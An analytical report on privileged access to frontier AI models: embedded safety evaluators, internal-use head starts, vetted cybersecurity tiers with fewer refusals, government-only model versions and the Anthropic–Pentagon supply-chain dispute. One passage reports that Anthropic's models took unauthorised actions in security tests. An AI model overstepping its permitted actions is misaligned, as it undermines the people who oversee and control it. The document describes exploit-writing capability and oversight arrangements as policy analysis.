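| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Depending on the task, assessors may see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

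A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a research team has been using an unreleased model since August. If Apollo finds no other proof and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least alert readers to a gap.

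Several researchers say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but he knows first-hand how OpenAI works with outside evaluators, and the published terms support his main point, since an ordinary employee would not need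 approval to talk to colleagues.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson adds that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they can use an existing process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. That may be true of the claims the four will examine, but none of their published assignments covers how much unreleased models speed up OpenAI's research, which METR did estimate at Anthropic.

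Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. METR's work at Anthropic still gave the public information about unreleased models and an estimate of the speed-up, so outsiders can answer some of the relevant questions even with incomplete access.

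### Signs to look for

The most useful fact is the date when the developer's researchers first used a model for their own work. Companies have little reason to publicize it. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier developer starts to train a new model or use it internally, which would create a dated record even for models that are never released. For now, observers have to look for the date in system cards and evaluators' reports.

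It also matters who inside the company may use the model. Access for a security team alone points to testing, while access for the teams that train new models points to internal use. Automated research agents should count as users too. A company can delay "full internal deployment" while some of its staff already have access, so such phrases need careful reading. Anthropic's highly restricted computing clusters make the weights harder to steal, but they don't rule out internal use, because researchers could still send requests to a model that runs there.

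Some pauses have limited developers as well as their customers. After its models took unauthorised actions in security tests, Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and briefly stopped its own tests of pre-release models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. However, a pause in training does not stop staff from using a finished model.

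The developer's head start in research is the access delay measured from the day its researchers are first allowed to use the model to build its successor.

According to Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. If a future model finished training four months before its release, Anthropic's researchers could still use it for more than three months before the public could under the 14-day rule, and for one to two months under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

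## Vetted users, identity checks and models with fewer safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity. Approved users may get a model that isn't on sale to the public, or a publicly available one that refuses fewer of their requests.

### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage.

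Anthropic justified the restriction with examples of flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD fix to a public notice of 25 March and saw that the surrounding code was 27 years old. His check confirms that the bug was real, but doesn't show how much help the model had in finding it.

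The larger change was in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Willison quotes Anthropic's own comparison on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives some outside support. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May.

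On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that gave up precision and also blocked legitimate cyber work.

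In August, after the export-control suspension ended, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product and began helping security companies build it into theirs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model. Someone who only receives a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit.

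On 6 October, Anthropic began accepting applications for Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program and started moving Glasswing members into the programme. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an older version that covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Open-source maintainers could request Mythos from launch, but other individual researchers had to wait 182 days to apply.

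### Anthropic's three tiers

The current help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets these terms:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
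| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. Only the cyber safeguards change between tiers, so the tier determines how much the model refuses.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and name the tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough. But Glasswing members move into this tier automatically, and an October copy of the same page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), adds that they need no new approval for current models. A company that Anthropic invited in April can therefore have access that Anthropic might refuse to a similar company applying today.

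Approved organisations may use the models only on their own code and systems. To do security work for customers, they need a second approval for each service, and the customers may not send requests to the model themselves. These rules stop a vetted company from passing its access to an unvetted one, and they let Anthropic decide which companies can sell security services based on its strongest model.

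### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page.

| Level | What the user gets | What the user must provide |
|---|---|---|
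| Standard | General models with standard safeguards | No cyber vetting |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Approval; individuals also need an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and newer models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval as an organisation, stronger verification and access controls |

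Users need an additional approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model in the programme. Blue users can run GPT-6 Astra and its successors, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users of Astra.

An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how responses differ by access level. When a user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and the trusted-access version writes it. When the user asks to run the exploit against a live target, the trusted-access version refuses and GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

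In August, OpenAI measured how many of a set of sensitive requests, such as exploit development and getting past a login, each version completed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.6 Cyber, available with Daybreak Red: 95%

Blue therefore added half a percentage point, and Red added another 93 points. OpenAI built this set from work that Blue isn't meant for, so Blue should help much more with ordinary defence. GPT-5.6 Cyber also had extra training in cybersecurity, which may explain part of its lead. But anyone whose job is to write exploits needs Red, and individuals can't apply for it.

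The account-security rules exist because anyone who takes over a vetted account also gets its permissions. An individual applying for Blue must set up at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key. OpenAI then turns off passwords and email recovery. A user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose access to the account. Completing the security setup and identity check doesn't guarantee approval.

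### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, including governments, operators of essential services and large technology platforms. Partners get a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and an agent that writes and checks code fixes. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can use new capabilities.

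Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google investigates each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners must limit access to their own security teams, track who uses it, and not share or resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs non-customers to its sign-up pages, so in practice applicants must first become customers. This gives Google a commercial as well as a safety reason to run the programme.

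Fairwind partners were also among the first to get Google's general-purpose flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Google gave no date for public release at the time, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, told CNBC that starting this way gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders as soon as possible. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports her remarks and notes that thousands of Google employees were already using the model.

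About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Patching a serious flaw in open-source software takes two weeks on average, according to Anthropic. Argon's early users could have fixed the worst problems if they found them immediately, but hardly a long list of them. Such a short delay also leaves little time for a private advantage to build up.

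### How an identity check works

"Know your customer" is a banking term for checking who a client is before doing business with them. AI developers have taken over the method and added questions about the applicant's work. Anthropic's version for an organisation runs as follows, according to its programme page and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*:

1. An administrator applies from the account that will use the model. Approval does not carry over to the organisation's other accounts.
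2. The administrator enters the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.
3. The administrator photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.
4. The organisation describes its security work, supplies evidence for the tier it wants, and attests that it has the required security controls.
5. Anthropic approves the application, asks for more information, grants a lower tier or refuses.
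6. For business accounts, the administrator usually has to switch on access for particular staff. By default, Anthropic then keeps data from their use of Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse.

A passport shows who is applying but not what they intend to do. A criminal with a real passport and company could pass the first three steps. The identity check still helps because it connects later misuse to a name and makes it harder for a banned user to come back. Most evidence about intent has to come from the applicant's past work and from monitoring.

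Even a fairly accurate check can refuse far more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check stops 90% of them but also refuses 5% of honest applicants. It stops 90 malicious applicants and lets 10 through. It also refuses 495 honest ones (5% of 9,900), about 85% of everyone it turns away, so a refused applicant in this example is probably honest. That may still be a good trade if each of the 90 could have caused great damage.

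### Honest users who don't pass

Independent researchers lose the most. Individuals can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and to OpenAI for Blue, while Google's programme is for organisations. None of the three offers individuals a standard way to get the tools for writing exploits, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Competition between developers, which usually gives a rejected customer an alternative, does little for independent researchers because all three set nearly the same limits.

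A researcher could register a company to apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts a testing firm that has one strong proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without such proof, a firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and show recent work for clients. A new company with one excellent tester would not meet the first two requirements, while large firms already have most of the paperwork.

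Anthropic accepts only physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID, and rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones. A refugee with only temporary papers may therefore fail the check for a reason unrelated to hacking. The evidence must also match the person being verified, which can be difficult for security researchers who publish only under a pseudonym.

People who handle confidential material may qualify for access but be unable to accept the terms. An investigator who uses a model to analyse a client's stolen files may have promised not to leave copies with anyone else. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default, and Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from data storage either. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it for internal use, and is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the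 data themselves. Both options favour customers large enough to negotiate.

Defenders who would pass vetting can still fail to get access in time. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use frontier models while responding to an attack. He thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it does so only for organisations that apply before they need it. Even Anthropic's two-day target is slow for an organisation under attack.

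### Invitation or published criteria

Inviting users works well in an emergency. Anthropic could start with organisations whose software almost everyone depends on, without first sorting through thousands of applications, and a small group has fewer accounts that could be stolen. But an organisation that wasn't invited had no rule it could cite to challenge the decision. Outsiders also can't check the estimate of 100 million people per attack, because Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

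A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI presented its programme as the alternative. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria and rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had an obvious interest in the contrast. At first, it also limited its most permissive model to selected security vendors, organisations and researchers.

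The two companies have since become more alike. Anthropic now publishes a list of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. The list is specific enough that most firms can check whether they have the evidence, though Anthropic warns that having it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI still considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Reviewers could easily disagree about who meets that standard, and it favours companies that are already influential.

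Companies can also remove criteria they have published. Anthropic's October page listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including laws that might force it to hand over access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. The current page does not include that list. Anthropic may still apply the same reasons, but an applicant refused under them is now less likely to work out why. The applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but it is hard to choose that evidence without knowing what was wrong the first time.

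### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several told the company that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

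The 10,000 figure is good evidence that Mythos Preview was useful, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld most details to avoid helping attackers exploit unpatched flaws. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited, how many the partners have repaired, or how many a public model would have found. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

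Anthropic published much more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which is separate from the partners' total:

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Still high or critical after the check | 1,094 (62.4%) |
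| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, because the maintainers had asked for them directly.)

The flaws the model reported were usually real, but it often overrated their severity. These rates may not hold for the partners' 10,000 findings, because the partners may have checked them before counting them.

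Only 75 of the 530 reported flaws (about 14%) had a known patch. Anthropic points out that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that it had probably missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. So for a while, Anthropic and the firms that checked its findings knew of hundreds of serious flaws in widely used software that the maintainers didn't know about. A list like that is a source of power, even if Anthropic was working to get the flaws fixed.

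### Time to patch, or a private advantage

The repair figures are the best argument for Glasswing. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have started searching the same code while maintainers were still working through their first reports. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to create excitement about it. Much of the benefit also reaches people outside the programme, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer.

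Glasswing's critics can accept all of this and still object to which companies got the advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products. Early use of Mythos Preview let their engineers learn how to work with such a model before excluded competitors could, and installing the resulting patches doesn't give competitors that experience. In August, Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into partners' products, and other vendors could ask to join. Companies outside the programme had a partial substitute in a public scanning tool running Opus 4.7, which customers used to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of launch. The Firefox results suggest that these companies had no comparable substitute for writing exploits.

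Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That was a reason to make repairs quickly, and it also meant Anthropic could not expect to be the only developer with such a model for long. Its conduct since then fits the safety explanation fairly well. Within six months it went from giving access to about 50 organisations to taking open applications, and individuals can now use Mythos for defensive work. The automatic place in the top tier for Glasswing members fits less well, because the urgent need for a head start in April does not explain why those companies should face an easier test than newcomers in October.

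## Government-only versions and government early access

The US government helps Anthropic decide which companies get its most permissive cyber tier. It is also a customer, and it can get models on terms that no private company is offered. A government can have three things that the public does not.

One kind of government-only version is the same model that companies buy, running on a secure network of computers approved for sensitive data. An analyst can paste in a secret document without it leaving the government's systems. The government gains confidentiality but no new ability, since other customers, such as newspapers, can buy the same model.

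Another kind of government-only version refuses fewer prompts. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts that a version for disease researchers would have answered.

The last kind of government access is to a stronger model than others have, or to the same model before others get it. Until others catch up, the government and the developer can do things that no one else can.

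Fewer refusals and earlier access matter more for control because they change what a government can do relative to the people it governs. If a security agency's model writes exploits and a newspaper's model refuses to, the agency can break into the newspaper's systems more easily than the newspaper can test its own defences.

### What Claude Gov allows

The most detailed public account of a government version comes from a lawsuit. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The table describes the terms as of January 2026 and draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

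| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| What Anthropic can see | Customers' requests, which it may monitor for misuse | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Standard terms | Fewer limits; allows offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection |
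| Control after delivery | Anthropic can change or withdraw the model | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |

The Pentagon's terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it has delivered a model, Anthropic is much like a developer who has published the weights, except that only one customer has them. It can still refuse to supply the next model. These facts rest largely on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government did not dispute them in court.

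OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every AI contract with the department must allow "any lawful use". The two are hard to reconcile without reading the contracts. Perhaps OpenAI got an exception, or perhaps its limits cover only what the department already considers unlawful. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though his company was losing the work that OpenAI had just won.

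Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems. Hegseth's instruction applies to Google and xAI as well, so their contracts should also contain the lawful-use clause.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with earlier access. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

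1. A classified benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners.

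Some press reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The public may in fact wait much longer, because the partners' period comes in between:

government's lead over the public = government's window + time when only partners have the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for vetted partners 63 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. If a full 30-day government window had preceded that announcement, the government would have been 93 days (30 + 63) ahead of the public.

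The May draft allowed up to 90 days, which would have made the lead 153 days. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the shorter window only a minor win for the industry because the government still sets the standard and helps choose the partners.

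Cutting the window by two-thirds probably cuts the government's advantage by less than that. An agency that finds a flaw in a foreign network on the fifth day can keep it secret and still use it after the thirtieth, until somebody else finds and repairs it. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the agency itself has a use for early access to them because it spies on foreign systems as well as defending American ones.

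The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause limits only how officials may read that section. It does not rule out such a requirement under their existing legal powers, which another part of the order leaves intact. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

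Developers may feel pressure to take part anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers cooperated during the first eight weeks because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying. She has no direct evidence of their reasoning, but during those weeks the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models.

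### A secret framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman chose to mention it.

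There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe, and thinks the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start. That could help with offensive and defensive cyber operations, which any government would want to keep private. If he is right, the framework is more privileged access than safety check, and the public has more reason to ask about its limits.

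De Mooy proposes that officials publish the cyber abilities that make a model "covered" but keep the test questions secret. Developers and the public would then know which models the rules apply to. For decades, the government did the same with encryption exports: it published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified.

The order provides for "use" and nondisclosure requirements when a developer hands over a model. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether these requirements limit the government to testing or let the NSA use the model in its own operations. A log entry for a covered model should therefore record the government's permitted uses as unknown.

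### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

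Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so allowing any lawful use would permit too much.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

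Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed within a week.

The government's later behaviour fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's ordinary model, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, the company's most restricted one, according to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court.

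### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
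| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Effect | Blocks the wider measures against Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she found the much broader punishment unlawful.

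The Washington majority held that the second law did not require hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the law depended on what the company did. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

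That fear was based partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If this refusal was the CDC episode, it is weak evidence about the Pentagon, because the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

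The two courts also disagreed about motive on the same underlying facts. Lin saw retaliation for speech. The Washington majority concluded that the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy and followed from its refusal of a contract term, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judges who had the parties' emails couldn't agree on why the restriction happened, so outside observers should be cautious about their own guesses.

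For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while other agencies may use it. Defence contractors can't use it in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, but three successes are little evidence of how often such requests fail.

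The two sides still describe the limits differently. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description goes well beyond the two uses in the court record.

### A supplier's limits as a check on the state

Restrictions usually raise the worry that a developer is keeping power for itself. Here the developer was refusing to help a government that already has an army, police and intelligence agencies, so its limits could make power less concentrated. If AI takes over the work of officials who might have refused to watch a whole population, a supplier's refusal can partly replace the check those officials provided.

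Refusal by companies is a fragile check, because a government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies could do the job and each has a 70% probability of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If punishing one company lowers each probability to 50%, the chance falls to about 6%. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and its competitors are probably aware of this.

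This is also why the scope of the punishment mattered more for control than the loss of one contract. If a government only changes supplier, other companies can still set limits and accept losing that customer. Refusing costs a company much more when the government can cut it off from every defence contractor.

### Who should decide

The government answers that decisions about war belong to elected leaders and those who answer to them. In April, after the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but citizens have no vote on who runs Anthropic. If the military depended on one company's model, that company would in effect set defence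 policy through its terms of service.

As an example of what worried him, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but even this one would have given a private company a say during an attack, which no military could accept.

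Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. The disagreement was therefore largely about who would interpret the limits. "All lawful uses" leaves the first judgment about what is lawful to the executive branch, which often makes it in secret, while Anthropic's terms would let a company object even where no court had ruled.

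The democratic argument is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument is a much weaker reason for punishing a company that refuses to sell, because Anthropic's refusal left elected leaders free to choose a policy and find another supplier to carry it out. Congress could settle much of the matter by legislating on both uses, so that neither Anthropic nor Hegseth would be deciding alone.

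### What to look for in a government deal

The log should first record any features exclusive to the government version. Few outsiders can test that version, but its usage policy may list tasks that the public version refuses, and the log should include each of them. It should also include the date of first government use. A contract for the ordinary model on a secure network needs only a short entry, whatever its dollar value.

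Secret terms are harder to judge, partly because the public learns most about deals that go wrong. Anthropic's two limits became widely known because the company and the Pentagon argued about them in public. The court's order then described the monitoring in Claude Gov and quoted the negotiators' emails. A supplier that quietly accepted every demand would leave no such record, so the absence of a dispute is poor evidence that a government's terms are modest.

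Whether the institutions that oversee the executive have comparable tools also matters. If an agency uses AI to sort through millions of intercepted messages, an inspector with a few staff and a commercial chatbot can't check much of its work. The inspector would need a similar model on the same classified network, and records of how the agency used its own. Claude Gov's risk scores might help an inspector find the prompts worth reading, if the agency keeps the scores and has to hand them over.

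In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. That was a good sign, but the GSA is part of the executive branch. On 27 February 2026, it told agencies that USAi, a shared government AI service, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. Legislators and judges who get their AI through an executive agency could lose it in the same way, perhaps during a dispute with the president. The June order also gives Congress and the courts no role in deciding which models are covered or who gets them early.

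## When a government decides who else may use a model

In June 2026, the US government stopped people from using two models that Anthropic had already released, then chose who could regain access to one of them first. Ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of new models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back a model at the government's request.

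| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals; Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
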